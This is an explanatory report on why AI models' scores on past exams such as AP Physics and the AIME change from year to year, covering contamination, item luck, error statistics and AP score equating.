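# Year-to-year swings in AI models' scores on past exams: contamination, question difficulty and the stability of rankings

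## Past exams as tests of AI models

Developers and independent researchers often test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on exams that schools and professional bodies wrote for people. Most of these are past exams, such as a school-leaving paper, a medical specialty test or a mathematics competition from an earlier year. The evaluator gives the model the questions and grades its answers much as an examiner would grade a student's. Most readers already know how to interpret the resulting percentage or grade, but it can be unstable. A model may score 95% on one year's exam and 75% on the next year's, and the difference may be due to the exam, the model's training data or chance.

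### The AP exam

Advanced Placement (AP) is a program of college-level courses for high-school students, run by the US non-profit College Board. Most courses end in an exam, and College Board's *2025 AP Exams* (2025) reports 6.25 million exams that year. According to College Board's *AP Exam Timing and Structure*, most exams last two to three hours and have two sections. In the multiple-choice section, students pick one of four or five options and lose no points for wrong answers. In the free-response section, they write an essay, work through a problem or, in some subjects, speak. A computer scores the multiple-choice section. More than 31,000 high-school and college teachers score the free-response section each June, after practicing with official scoring guidelines that state what a response must contain to earn each point.

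College Board then weights the two section scores and adds them into a composite, for example 109 points out of 120. Cut points on the composite scale determine the final score, from 1 to 5. NYC Public Schools' *Advanced Placement (AP)* describes a 5 as "extremely well qualified", comparable to an A or A+ in the college course, and a 3 as "qualified"; a 1 carries no recommendation. According to College Board's *About AP Scores*, a 3 this year is meant to reflect the same achievement as a 3 last year. This requires equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores on exams of different difficulty comparable.

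In this report, an *item* is one scored question, or one separately scored part of a question. The first free-response question of the 2025 Physics 1 exam contains several items, and part A(i) alone is worth two points, according to the scoring commentary in College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2025). A *form* is one version of an exam, with its own items. The *exam year* is the year in which students took a form, regardless of when a model answered it. In *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave four models the forms from 2015 to 2025 in the last three months of 2025, so their data cover ten exam years (there was no standard exam in 2020) but only one testing period. A *raw score* is the share of possible points earned, with no correction for how hard the form was. Evaluators of AI models mostly report raw scores.

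### Why evaluators like past exams

Unlike tests written only for machines, past exams let evaluators compare a model's result with the distribution of students' scores on the same questions. Utter's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* reports that, of the 164,481 students who took the 2024 AP Physics 1 exam, 10.2% earned a 5 and 26.6% earned a 1, with a mean score of 2.59.

The grading rules are also public. Anyone can download the free-response questions from the latest three years, with their scoring guidelines, sample answers and score distributions, from College Board's *AP Physics 1* page. Older material still circulates, and Paul and colleagues could use public questions and official guidelines for all ten of their exam years. A new version of the exam appears each spring, and models trained before then cannot have learned from it.

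The best-known early use of past exams to test an AI model came with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results on 15 AP exams: nine 5s, four 4s, and a 2 in each of the two English exams. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had earned a 1 in Calculus BC, where GPT-4 earned a 4. Single results like these can hide a lot of variation. OpenAI reported a final score on one form per subject, and the model answered each free-response question once. To convert points to the 1–5 scale, the company used calculators from a study website, which were based on scoring guidelines from 2019 and 2020, although the free-response questions came from 2022. The scale is also coarse. About 15% of students earn a 5 in AP Biology, so a model could lose many raw points from one exam year to the next and keep its 5. Detecting swings between years therefore requires raw scores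 on several forms.

Within weeks, *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objected that outsiders could hardly replicate OpenAI's results without its data sets, and cited evidence from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that OpenAI had done some of its testing on training data. On the university exam in that study, GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points, 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5 and about as many as the average student.

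### How an exam gets into a model

A language model learns from a large body of text, much of it from the internet. Its *training cutoff* is the date after which little or none of that text was written. *Contamination* occurs when a model scores higher because the exam's questions or answers influenced how the model was trained or selected. By this definition, a question's presence in the training data is not contamination if it doesn't affect the score.

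Exam questions most often get into training data because they have been published online. Programs that collect training text can download the same AP exams that evaluators use, along with worked solutions posted by teachers and students. Competition problems spread in the same way through sites such as Art of Problem Solving, a large online community for school mathematics. While checking GPT-4, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in the training set, and it dropped that benchmark from its results. It also found that the training data contained a minority of the exam problems, so it rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only for copies that a search can recognize.

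Comparing a model's training cutoff with an exam's date is the simplest way to rule out contamination, but it is easy to choose the wrong date. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested three OpenAI models on medical specialty exams that the Polish authorities had published on April 3, 2023. Two of the models had training data only up to September 2021, which seemed to rule out contamination. The third had data up to December 2023, but the risk still looked small because the answer keys were in separate compressed files and contained only question numbers and letters. However, the study also notes that doctors who had taken an exam may have discussed its questions online before any official release. By that reasoning, the training cutoff should be compared with the day people sat the exam, which can be much earlier than the day of publication.

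Contamination can also happen without the model training on any exam text. If a developer trains several versions of a model, tests each on the same past exam and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high, because part of the version's lead comes from how well it happened to suit those questions. The same problem arises when an evaluator tunes prompts or grading methods on the exam used for the final result. For most of its exams, OpenAI collected multiple-choice sections in pairs, adjusted its methods on one section and ran the other once for the reported score.

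### A "suspicious" gap

By April 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had tested a range of them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students who place in the top 5% of a qualifying exam. The AIME has two forms a year, each with 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The typical student correctly answers four to six of the 15 questions on a form. The questions get harder as the form goes on. Epoch AI, a research group, rates the first three at 2 on a ten-point scale of competition difficulty and the last two at 6.

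For its *AIME Benchmark*, Vals AI gave each model the 2024 and 2025 exams, sixty questions in all, and ran each set eight times. It noted that the questions and answers were public and called it "suspicious" that the models had done significantly better on the older set.

The calendar gives the suspicion some weight. The 2024 questions came out in February 2024 and the 2025 questions in February 2025. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which led the table with 86.5%, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that scored 74.0%, were both released in January 2025. Either could have trained on the answers to the 2024 forms, and neither could have trained on the answers to the 2025 forms. What the dates establish, though, is an opportunity. They would be exactly the same if leaked answers had added nothing to the scores, and at least three other explanations fit a drop from 2024 to 2025:

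- **A harder form.** The 2025 questions may have been more difficult for anyone, in which case students' scores should have fallen too.
- **Luck in the items.** Thirty questions are a small sample of mathematics, and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The 2024 set may have happened to contain more problems of the kinds that these models handle well, without being easier for people.
- **Noise from run to run.** Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

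Averaging over Vals AI's eight runs reduces the random variation between attempts fairly well. It doesn't reduce the luck of which questions appear, because all eight runs use the same thirty, and it doesn't correct for a harder exam or leaked answers. Several causes can act at once. For example, the 2025 exams could be somewhat harder and the 2024 scores somewhat inflated.

Two questions are easily confused when scores differ between years. The first is whether a score is inflated, meaning that it overstates how the model would do on questions it has never seen. The second is whether the models would rank in the same order on another form of the exam. If leaked answers raised every model's 2024 score by ten points, all the scores would be inflated but the ranking would not change. On a brand-new form, the scores could be free of inflation while the order of two close models still depended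 on which problems the organizers chose. Vals AI saw a hint of this in its results, where different models answered different problems correctly and none mastered the whole set. The size of a swing does not answer either question, even when it is as large as the 28 points between one model's best and worst exam years in Paul and colleagues' AP Physics data.

### Frontier models in late 2026

School exams are largely no longer hard for the strongest current models. On the archived page for Vals AI's *AIME*, last updated in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 98.13%. o3 Mini is 32nd, with practically the same score it had when it ranked first a year earlier. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. It has also removed the word "suspicious" from the page and now writes only that performance "can vary significantly between the 2024 and 2025 question sets".

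Models also score near the maximum on other exams. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and a Harvard–MIT student tournament. The MathArena team has retired its competition tests because of saturation and concerns about contamination, but still considers them useful for evaluating smaller models and new research methods. In *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a study of essays for the Polish school-leaving exam in history, every model except the older GPT-4o averaged at least 14.4 points out of 15 in each of three exam years.

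High scores on brand-new exams are harder to attribute to leaked answers. In June 2026 the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News gave eight models that month's gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, using questions pieced together from copies online. According to its report, *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first in the science track with 708 points out of 750. Beyond school exams, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

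Paul and colleagues tested free or standard versions of models available in late 2025 on AP Physics. The models averaged between 82% and 92%, which is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 would score. Differences between models and swings between years also shrink as scores approach 100%, a *ceiling effect*. Large swings therefore occur mostly among older, smaller and cheaper models, or on harder tests. MathArena now draws questions from new research papers every month. Between its September and October 2026 sets, the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the platform, fell from 64.2% to 45.7%, while that of GPT-6.1 Sol, the overall leader, fell by about one point.

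## The statistics of a score that changes between years

A model's score on one exam reflects several influences, most of which can cause a swing between years. Specialists in educational testing separate such influences with generalizability theory, which treats a score as a sum of effects and estimates how much each one varies. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) introduces the method with students, essay prompts and raters. Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) replaces the students with AI systems.

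For a model tested on one year's form, the sum is:

raw score = overall mean + model effect + year effect + model-by-year interaction + item-set luck + run-to-run noise

The overall mean is the average over all the models and years of interest. The model effect is the difference between one model's long-run average and that mean, and it is what a ranking should reflect. The year effect is the part of a change that all models share, so a harder form lowers every score by the same amount. The model-by-year interaction is whatever else a model gains or loses in a particular year. It would include both the advantage that an optics-heavy physics form gives a model good at optics and the advantage that leaked answers give a model trained on them. Item-set luck comes from which of the many possible items the examiners chose. Run-to-run noise comes from the model's randomness when it answers the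 same items again.

Suppose the overall mean is 80 and model A is 5 points better than average. The 2025 form is 10 points harder than usual, but it suits A, which adds 3 points. A happens to lose 2 points on the particular items chosen and gains 1 point from a lucky run. The evaluator sees only the final score of 77.

Item-set luck can affect all models alike or only some of them. Some items are hard for every model, and a form with many of them lowers all scores, just as a harder year would. Because each item appears on only one form, an evaluator with one form per year can't tell whether a low average reflects a harder year or an unlucky draw of items. Other items are hard for one model and easy for another, and these can change the order of the models. This kind of disagreement can be large among people. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* reports a set of student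 tasks whose average difficulty had a variance (the average squared deviation) of 0.092, while the interaction between students and tasks had a variance of 0.493, more than five times as large.

### Same form or different forms

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a model A that scored 50% on this year's exam and a model B that scored 60% on last year's. B may be the better model, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both had taken the same exam, the ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that B is better.

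When two models take the same version of an exam, both scores contain the same year effect, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The subtraction also removes the chance effect of drawing questions that are hard for every model. When an evaluator compares model A's 2024 score with model B's 2025 score, the year effects differ, and their difference remains in the result.

Generalizability theory expresses this with two error variances. For one form with n items, each answered k times, they are:

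relative error variance = V(model × year) + V(model × item)/n + V(run)/(n × k)

absolute error variance = relative error variance + V(year) + V(item)/n

V is the variance of an effect. The formulas adapt those that Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give for tests in which each item belongs to only one condition, here one exam year. They treat the forms as "randomly parallel", meaning each is a random draw from the same large supply, so the forms can differ in difficulty.

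These are the error variances of a single score. The difference between two models' scores has twice the relative error variance if both took the same form, and twice the absolute error variance if they took forms from different years. The change in one model's score from one year to the next also has twice the absolute error variance, because subtracting the scores cancels only the model effect. In Brennan's essay example, with three prompts and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12, so ranking the students is somewhat more reliable than estimating their level.

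Adding questions to an exam reduces the item and run terms, but only adding exam years reduces V(model × year). Anand found a close parallel in tests that use another AI model as the judge, where some judges favor some systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, rankings from 30 questions and two judges were as reliable as rankings from 77 questions and one judge. With a single judge, the rankings could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability, however many questions were used.

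Estimating these variances takes more exam years than most comparisons include. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used simulated ratings from three AI models to estimate the variance between the models' average ratings at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator with two old exams and one new one has only three years to work from, so their estimate of V(year) would be about as imprecise.

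Whether luck in which questions appear counts as error depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know which model does best on the 2024 form doesn't need the result to hold for other forms. Wang gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where the goal is to learn those particular questions. Brennan puts the reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.74 if the essay prompts count as a sample of possible prompts and at 0.88 if the same prompts would always return, though the higher figure applies only to those prompts. Most people who compare models on past exams want to know how the models would do on other questions, so they should treat the exam questions as a sample.

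### Four patterns behind one 20-point swing

The tables below show hypothetical scores for models A and B on two old exams, which were public before the models' training cutoffs, and one new exam, which was not. In each table, A's highest and lowest scores differ by 20 points. The scores are treated as exact here, and luck and noise are discussed later.

| | Old exam 1 | Old exam 2 | New exam |
|---|---|---|---|
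| Model A | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Model B | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Here shared difficulty explains the whole swing. Old exam 2 was hard for both models, and A leads by five points on every exam. The swing would mislead only someone who compared scores from different exams. B's 90 on old exam 1 is 15 points higher than A's 75 on old exam 2, although A is the better model.

| | Old exam 1 | Old exam 2 | New exam |
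|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Model B | 75 | 95 | 85 |

A's scores have not changed, but the order is no longer stable. A leads by 20 points, then trails by 20, then ties, and both models average 85. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, is 0. The forms may have emphasized different topics, or A may have trained on the answers to one old exam and B on the answers to the other. In either case, a leaderboard based on a single old exam would show a clear winner, but which model won would depend on the exam chosen.

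| | Old exam 1 | Old exam 2 | New exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Model B | 85 | 85 | 85 |

This pattern is consistent with contamination of A. A's score drops 20 points on the new questions, while B's steady 85 suggests that the new form was no harder than the old ones. The ranking also reverses, so anyone relying on the old exams would pick the model that does worse on new questions. Another possible explanation is that the new form contained few items of the kind that A handles well, which would also produce a model-by-year interaction.

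| | Old exam 1 | Old exam 2 | New exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 70 |

A's row is the same again, but now B falls by 20 points too. The new form may be harder, or both models may have learned the old answers and gained equally from them. Either explanation would lower both scores by the same amount, so an evaluator would need outside evidence to tell them apart, such as students' results on the same three forms. The ranking is still as stable as in the first table, with A five points ahead on the old and new exams.

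### Difference-in-differences

The comparison with B can be turned into a single number. Economists call it a difference-in-differences:

difference-in-differences = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

When there are two old exams, the old score is their average. The result is 20 points in the table where only A's score falls on the new exam, and 0 in the other three tables. The result can therefore be 0 when nothing is wrong, when the models have no stable order, or when both are equally contaminated.

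The number of old exams also matters. In the table where the order flips, an evaluator who had only old exam 1 would calculate a difference-in-differences of +20 and might suspect A of contamination, while one who had only old exam 2 would get −20 and might suspect B. The average of the two is 0 because the errors happen to cancel.

The number measures contamination of A only if, without leaked answers, A and B would have lost the same number of points on the new form, which may not be true if the form happens to suit one of them. B also has to be uncontaminated. If leaked answers raised A's old scores by 20 points and B's by 15, the method would find only the 5-point difference. Finally, a lost point has to mean the same for both models, which it doesn't near the top of the scale.

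Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used human contestants as the comparison group instead of another model. They plotted models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of a competition against each other and drew a line through the scores that people at the same percentile had earned in each year. A model far to the 2024 side of the line had done better on the 2024 questions than the change in difficulty would explain. This method avoids the risk of choosing a contaminated model as B, but the evaluator must assume that a version that is harder for people is harder for models to the same degree.

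### How much luck thirty items allow

Real scores also contain luck. Its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a model's score on one form and the score it would average over an endless supply of similar items. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share correct and n the number of items. With 30 items at 80% correct, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Two exam years have separate items, so their errors add up as squares, and the standard error of the gap between them is 7.3 × √2, or 10.3 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, about 20 points. In other words, a model whose ability never changed could swing by 20 points between two equally hard 30-item forms roughly one time in twenty.

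Such swings are common when someone reports the best and worst of many years. Over ten forms of equal difficulty, the highest and lowest scores differ on average by about three standard errors, which is 22 points for this exam. With 100 independent items per form, the difference would be 12 points.

On short exams, the formula's intervals also contain the true score slightly less often than they should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the standard interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more reliable when there are few questions. For 24 correct answers out of 30, the standard interval runs from 66% to 94% and the Wilson interval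 from 63% to 90%.

If a model answers each item once, the standard error of its score reflects both luck in which items were set and run-to-run noise, and repeated runs reduce only the noise. Miller works out an example in which items range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Eight runs, as in Vals AI's test of the AIME, would cut it by 58%. For real models on a coding test, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs on the same item, so unlimited repetition would remove between 5% and 41% of the variance. Researchers still rely heavily on repetition. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, tested a new training method with fifty answers to each problem from the 2024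 and 2025 AIME and a 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. This makes run-to-run noise very small but does not reduce the uncertainty from using only ninety problems.

Evaluators can also make an exam look longer than it is by counting each repeated answer as a new item, which Miller warns against. Balunovic and colleagues write that they divide by the number of questions, but their published margins match the number of answers. For example, GPT-5 scored 55% on 20 problems from the programming site Project Euler, with four attempts at each, and the reported margin is 10.9 points. The formula gives 10.9 points for 80 independent items and 21.8 points for 20. The correct margin lies between the two, depending on how often the four answers to a problem agree.

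Reducing the randomness of the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Miller's examples, making a model always choose its most likely answer removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between items, because items the model used to get right only some of the time become items it always gets right or always gets wrong.

### Two models on the same items

Comparing two models on one form is more precise than comparing two years, and not only because the year effect cancels. Models tend to find the same items hard, so much of their luck is shared. To take advantage of this, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every item and works with the differences dᵢ, whose average is d̄:

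standard error of A − B = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores:

standard error of A − B = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 7.3 points and the correlation between them is 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 7.3 points, compared with 10.3 if the scores were uncorrelated. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score.

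Even when two models answer the same questions, the gap between their scores can be smaller than its standard error. Suppose model A solves 24 of 30 items and model B solves 22. Both solve 20 and both miss four, so A's lead depends on the other six, of which A solves four and B solves two. The lead is 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.2.

Extra runs are more useful in these paired comparisons. Wang found that once pairing removes the shared difficulty of the questions, run-to-run noise is typically larger than the remaining variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points to pass the usual test of significance in an unpaired comparison with one run, but only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison with many runs.

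The rule of thumb also indicates roughly how strong the evidence of contamination would be in the table where only A falls. With 30 items on each of the three forms, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is about 8.9 points, so the observed 20 points would be just over two standard errors. That is moderate evidence if the pair of models was chosen in advance, but weak evidence if someone searched dozens of pairs for the largest value.

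### Parts of the same question

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but the parts of a free-response question are not. They share a situation, a diagram and often a chain of calculation, so a model that misreads the diagram in part A may lose points in every later part. Five such parts therefore give less information than five separate questions.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for a model's tendency to get items in the same group right or wrong together. If the groups are of equal size g and any two items in a group have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (g − 1)ρ. On an exam with six questions of five parts each and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. At 80% correct, the standard error rises from 7.3 to 12.6 percentage points, which is what 10 independent items would give. For real reading tests with several questions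 about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the simple one in one case and 3 times in another.

To compare two models on the same exam, the evaluator applies the same correction to the item differences dᵢ. If both models misread the same diagram, the differences within that question stay small and the correction changes little. If only one misreads it, that model loses points on several items at once, and this single error can decide the ranking. The clustered formula needs many groups to work well. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also unreliable on small tests, and a free-response section may have only a handful of questions.

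### Scores near the maximum

Standard errors shrink as scores rise toward 100%. On 30 items, the standard formula gives 7.3 points at 80% correct, 4.0 at 95% and 2.6 at 98%. At 100% it gives zero, which would mean that the model is certain never to miss a question. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show that the formula fails. The Wilson interval for 30 correct answers out of 30 runs from 89% to 100%, so a perfect score is compatible with a model that misses one item in ten.

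The year effect also shrinks as scores approach 100%. Suppose a new form of the exam divides every model's odds of solving an item by three. A model that scored 80% on the old form, with odds of 4 to 1, falls to 57%, while a model that scored 98% falls only to 94%. The increase in difficulty is the same for both, but the first loses 23 points and the second loses 4, so a reader of the raw scores might well call the second model more consistent.

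The difference-in-differences is misleading here too. With the weaker model as A and the stronger one as B, it is 19 points, almost as large as in the table that suggested contamination, although neither model has seen any answers. Lee and Harris caution that moving between scales that stretch scores unevenly can change results markedly, as it does here. If the evaluator compared the logarithms of the odds, both models would show the same drop and the difference-in-differences would be zero. That only works if harder forms change the odds by a constant factor, so it is safer to compare models that start from similar scores.

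Contamination is also hard to detect in high scores. A model that would have scored 98% without leaked answers can gain at most two points from them. Scores of 97%, 98% and 98% on three old exams could come from a model that would do equally well on any version of the exam, or from one that has memorized all three and would score 80% on a new one.

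## Why students' AP scores change from year to year

When every model's score drops on the same new form, students' results are the obvious place to check whether the form was harder. For AP exams, the easiest result to find is the pass rate, the share of students who scored 3 or higher. The process that produces College Board's 1–5 scores is meant to cancel differences in difficulty between forms, so harder or easier questions mostly don't explain changes in that rate, although people often say they do.

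A pass rate can change for four reasons. The questions may be harder or easier. The students may be different, for example because more schools have started to offer the course. College Board may have redesigned the exam, with new topics or question types. Or it may have moved the cut scores, the number of points a student needs for each grade from 1 to 5.

The causes of a change in scores are easy to mix up. In 2014, 60.7% of students passed AP Physics B. The next year Physics 1 replaced it as the introductory exam, and only 39.2% passed, according to College Board's *Past AP Physics 1 Score Distributions*. College Board has since attributed the drop to the panel of educators that set the new cut scores. But the number of students taking the exam also rose from 93,574 to 171,074, and about 10,000 more students passed than the year before. Some of the drop may reflect a broader group of students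 taking a different exam.

### How equating works

College Board produces several versions of each exam every year and tries to make them equally hard. Small differences remain, so it equates the scores afterward. Its *Different Versions of Exams* describes two ways to do this.

In common-item equating, two forms share some questions, and students' results on those questions show whether one group is stronger than the other. Suppose an exam is worth 100 points and students needed 50 of them for a 3 last year. In simplified form, the calculation goes like this:

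1. Last year's students averaged 60 points, and this year's average 55.
2. Both forms include the same questions worth 20 points. Last year's students averaged 12 points on them (60%), and this year's average 11.6 (58%). This year's group is slightly weaker and would probably have averaged 58 on last year's form.
3. They averaged 55 on the new form, so the new form is three points harder.
4. The cut score for a 3 falls by three points, from 50 to 47.

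A student who would have earned 50 points on last year's exam earns about 47 on this year's harder one and still gets a 3. The pass rate may dip because the students are weaker, but not because the questions are harder.

Random-groups equating compares the difficulty of two exam versions without needing shared questions. On the regular exam day, College Board gives an additional version to about half the students at each school in a small, representative US sample, and the rest take the usual version. The two groups should be equally able on average, so if one version's average is three points lower, that version is three points harder, and its cut scores fall accordingly.

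Both methods produce estimates, and common-item equating also depends on keeping the shared questions secret. If this year's students had seen those questions in advance, they would look stronger than they were. College Board would overestimate the difficulty of the new form and set the cut scores too low.

If equating works, a hard form should lower students' raw averages but have little effect on their reported scores. Pass rates for AP Physics 1 fit this pattern. From 2015 to 2024, excluding the non-standard 2020 exam, they stayed between 39.2% and 47.3% and never changed by more than five percentage points from one year to the next.

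Equating works only between versions of an exam with the same content and design. College Board's *Additional Information for AP Students and Parents in California* explains that cut scores depend mainly on equating to a previous year's exam, but that a new or redesigned exam gets its first cut scores from standard setting, a separate process. Experts decide again how much a student must know for each grade. The pass rate can therefore jump after a redesign even if neither the students nor the difficulty of the questions has changed.

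### The 2025 jump in AP Physics 1

In 2025 the Physics 1 pass rate rose from 47.3% to 67.3%, and the share of 5s nearly doubled, from 10.2% to 19.8%. College Board had redesigned the exam and set new cut scores that year.

The increase in the number of students can explain very little of this. About 9,900 more students took the exam than in 2024, but nearly 40,000 more passed. Even if every additional student had passed and the rest had passed at the 2024 rate, the overall pass rate would have been about 50%.

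The redesign is a more plausible cause. According to College Board's *AP Physics Revisions for 2024-25*, the multiple-choice section went from 50 questions to 40 and dropped those that required more than one answer. The free-response section went from five questions to four, each of a new type announced in advance. Students had 25 minutes per free-response question instead of 18, but also had to learn a new unit on fluids.

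Predictable question types can make an exam easier to prepare for. Libby Wissing, who teaches AP math in Milwaukee, told Wisconsin Public Radio that this is true of the Precalculus exam. She now makes sure that her students have memorized the phrases they need for each question (Corrinne Hess, 2026, *More Wisconsin High Schoolers Passing AP Tests, But Some Question Why*).

Results from the other physics exams suggest that the new format was not enough to produce the jump. Physics 2 got the same changes in timing and question types, but its pass rate hardly moved. The table shows College Board's preliminary pass rates for the nine subjects that had standard setting in 2025.

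| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics 1 | 47% | 66% |
| Environmental Science | 54% | 69% |
| English Language | 55% | 74% |
| Human Geography | 56% | 65% |
| Psychology | 62% | 72% |
| Physics 2 | 71% | 72% |
| English Literature | 72% | 74% |
| Physics C: Electricity and Magnetism | 72% | 72% |
| Physics C: Mechanics | 76% | 72% |

Pass rates rose sharply in the subjects where they had been low and changed little in those where they were already above 70%. The nine rates spanned 29 percentage points before the new standards and only nine afterward. Changes in the questions or in students' knowledge are unlikely to have produced this pattern in such different subjects.

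The 2025 rise was also predictable. College Board's *AP Score Changes* (2024) reported that its new method of setting standards had consistently supported pass rates of 60% to 80%. It listed five subjects, including Physics 1, that had lower pass rates and had not yet had their standards set this way. Pass rates in four of them rose in 2025, as the table shows. The fifth, Latin, got its new standards in 2026, and its pass rate rose from 59% to 73%, according to College Board's *2026 AP Score Distributions* (2026). The Physics 1 pass rate stayed at 68% that year, so an unusually easy form in 2025 is not a good explanation for its earlier rise either.

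Most of the 20-point rise therefore probably came from the new cut scores. The exact share depends on how many of the 2025 students would have passed under the 2024 standard, which College Board's published summary of the standard setting does not include.

### Did standards fall?

Until 2022, College Board relied on panels of 10 to 18 educators, who reviewed an exam and estimated what share of students should earn each grade. It has since been replacing them with evidence-based standard setting. College Board's *Implementation of Evidence-Based Standard Setting for Advanced Placement Exams* (2024) describes how at least 100 college instructors typically compare the exam with their own courses, judge what grade of student could answer particular questions, and estimate how their students would do on the whole exam. College Board adds AP students' SAT scores and their grades in later college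 courses, and calculates how many students would earn each grade under various cut scores. Its staff then make the final decision.

Paul Peterson, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that this process has lowered standards. In Education Next's *Admissions Officers Beware*, he examines nine popular exams, whose average pass rate rose from about 52% in 2021 to 71% in 2025. Each exam's pass rate rose most in the year College Board first used the new method. Peterson finds no sign that students had improved that much. More students were taking AP exams, so the test-takers had probably not become a more select group, and US students' results on other national and international tests were flat or falling.

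This is good evidence that the method raised the scores, but Peterson overstates how neatly the exams divide between the old and new methods. He lists Physics C: Electricity and Magnetism among the exams still scored the old way, and he argues that pass rates fell almost entirely in exams outside the new system, including Physics C: Mechanics. But both physics exams had evidence-based standard setting in 2025. The drop in Mechanics is also a counterexample to John Moscatiello's claim in *The College Board's New Method for Raising AP Scores* that the method never lowers scores. Moscatiello runs a test-preparation company and has been one of the most persistent critics of the change.

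Trevor Packer, who runs College Board's AP program, replied in Education Next's *AP Exams Are as Rigorous as Ever* that equating keeps the difficulty of the exams consistent and that only the conversion of points into grades has become "more precise". In *Why Are Advanced Placement Scores Suddenly So High?*, a 2024 interview with Rick Hess, he denied that College Board starts from a predetermined pass rate. But he said it made the changes partly because college faculty and admissions officers had consistently told it that 60% to 80% of AP students should be able to pass.

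The first part of the reply doesn't really answer Peterson. If the questions are equally hard and the students are no better, a large rise in the pass rate means students need fewer points for a 3. Peterson calls Packer's statement about difficulty "technically correct" and objects to how points are converted to scores. College Board therefore has to show that the old cut scores were too high.

College Board has some evidence for this. The old panels could be erratic. One raised the AP Spanish Language pass rate from 56% in 2013 to 89% the following year. For Physics 1, College Board's *Key EBSS Findings* (2025) compares the eight professors involved in 2015 with 205 in 2025. The 205 reported that 86% of their own students earned a C or higher in the equivalent course, but estimated that only 64% would do so on the AP exam. By that estimate, a 67% pass rate for AP students is not obviously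 generous, especially as AP students tend to have higher SAT scores than the college students.

The data on later college courses are less conclusive. AP students with a 3 in Physics 1 averaged 3.21 in their next college physics course, on a scale where an A is 4.0. College students who had earned a B-minus, C-plus or C in the introductory course averaged 2.20. This suggests that the old requirement for a 3 was strict. But College Board acknowledges that such data come from students who earned their scores under the old standards. The data don't yet cover students who pass only because of the new ones. AP students with a 5 averaged 3.73, slightly below the 3.80 of college students who had earned an A. The share of 5s nearly doubled, although this comparison gives little reason to think that the old cut score for a 5 was too high.

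Three University of California faculty committees also had mixed views of the new method, according to a letter that Palazoglu (2026) circulated in *New College Board Scoring System for Advanced Placement (AP) Exams*. They thought it was probably more robust than small panels, at least at face value, but they had asked College Board for more concrete evidence that the scores were valid and consistent. The only published paper College Board had cited in support was mainly a conceptual framework from 2013.

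People also disagree about whether the questions have changed. Packer wrote that "the exams themselves have not changed", which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 redesign of the physics exams. Moscatiello (2026), in *The Decline and Fall of Rigor in Advanced Placement*, argues that AP exams have been getting easier for two decades because they require less knowledge, use simpler texts and give students more time. His clearest evidence comes from English. In an Education Next interview, *AP Exams Have Shown a Measurable Decline in Rigor for Years*, he estimates that the reading level of passages on the English Language exam has fallen by about four school grades since 2000.

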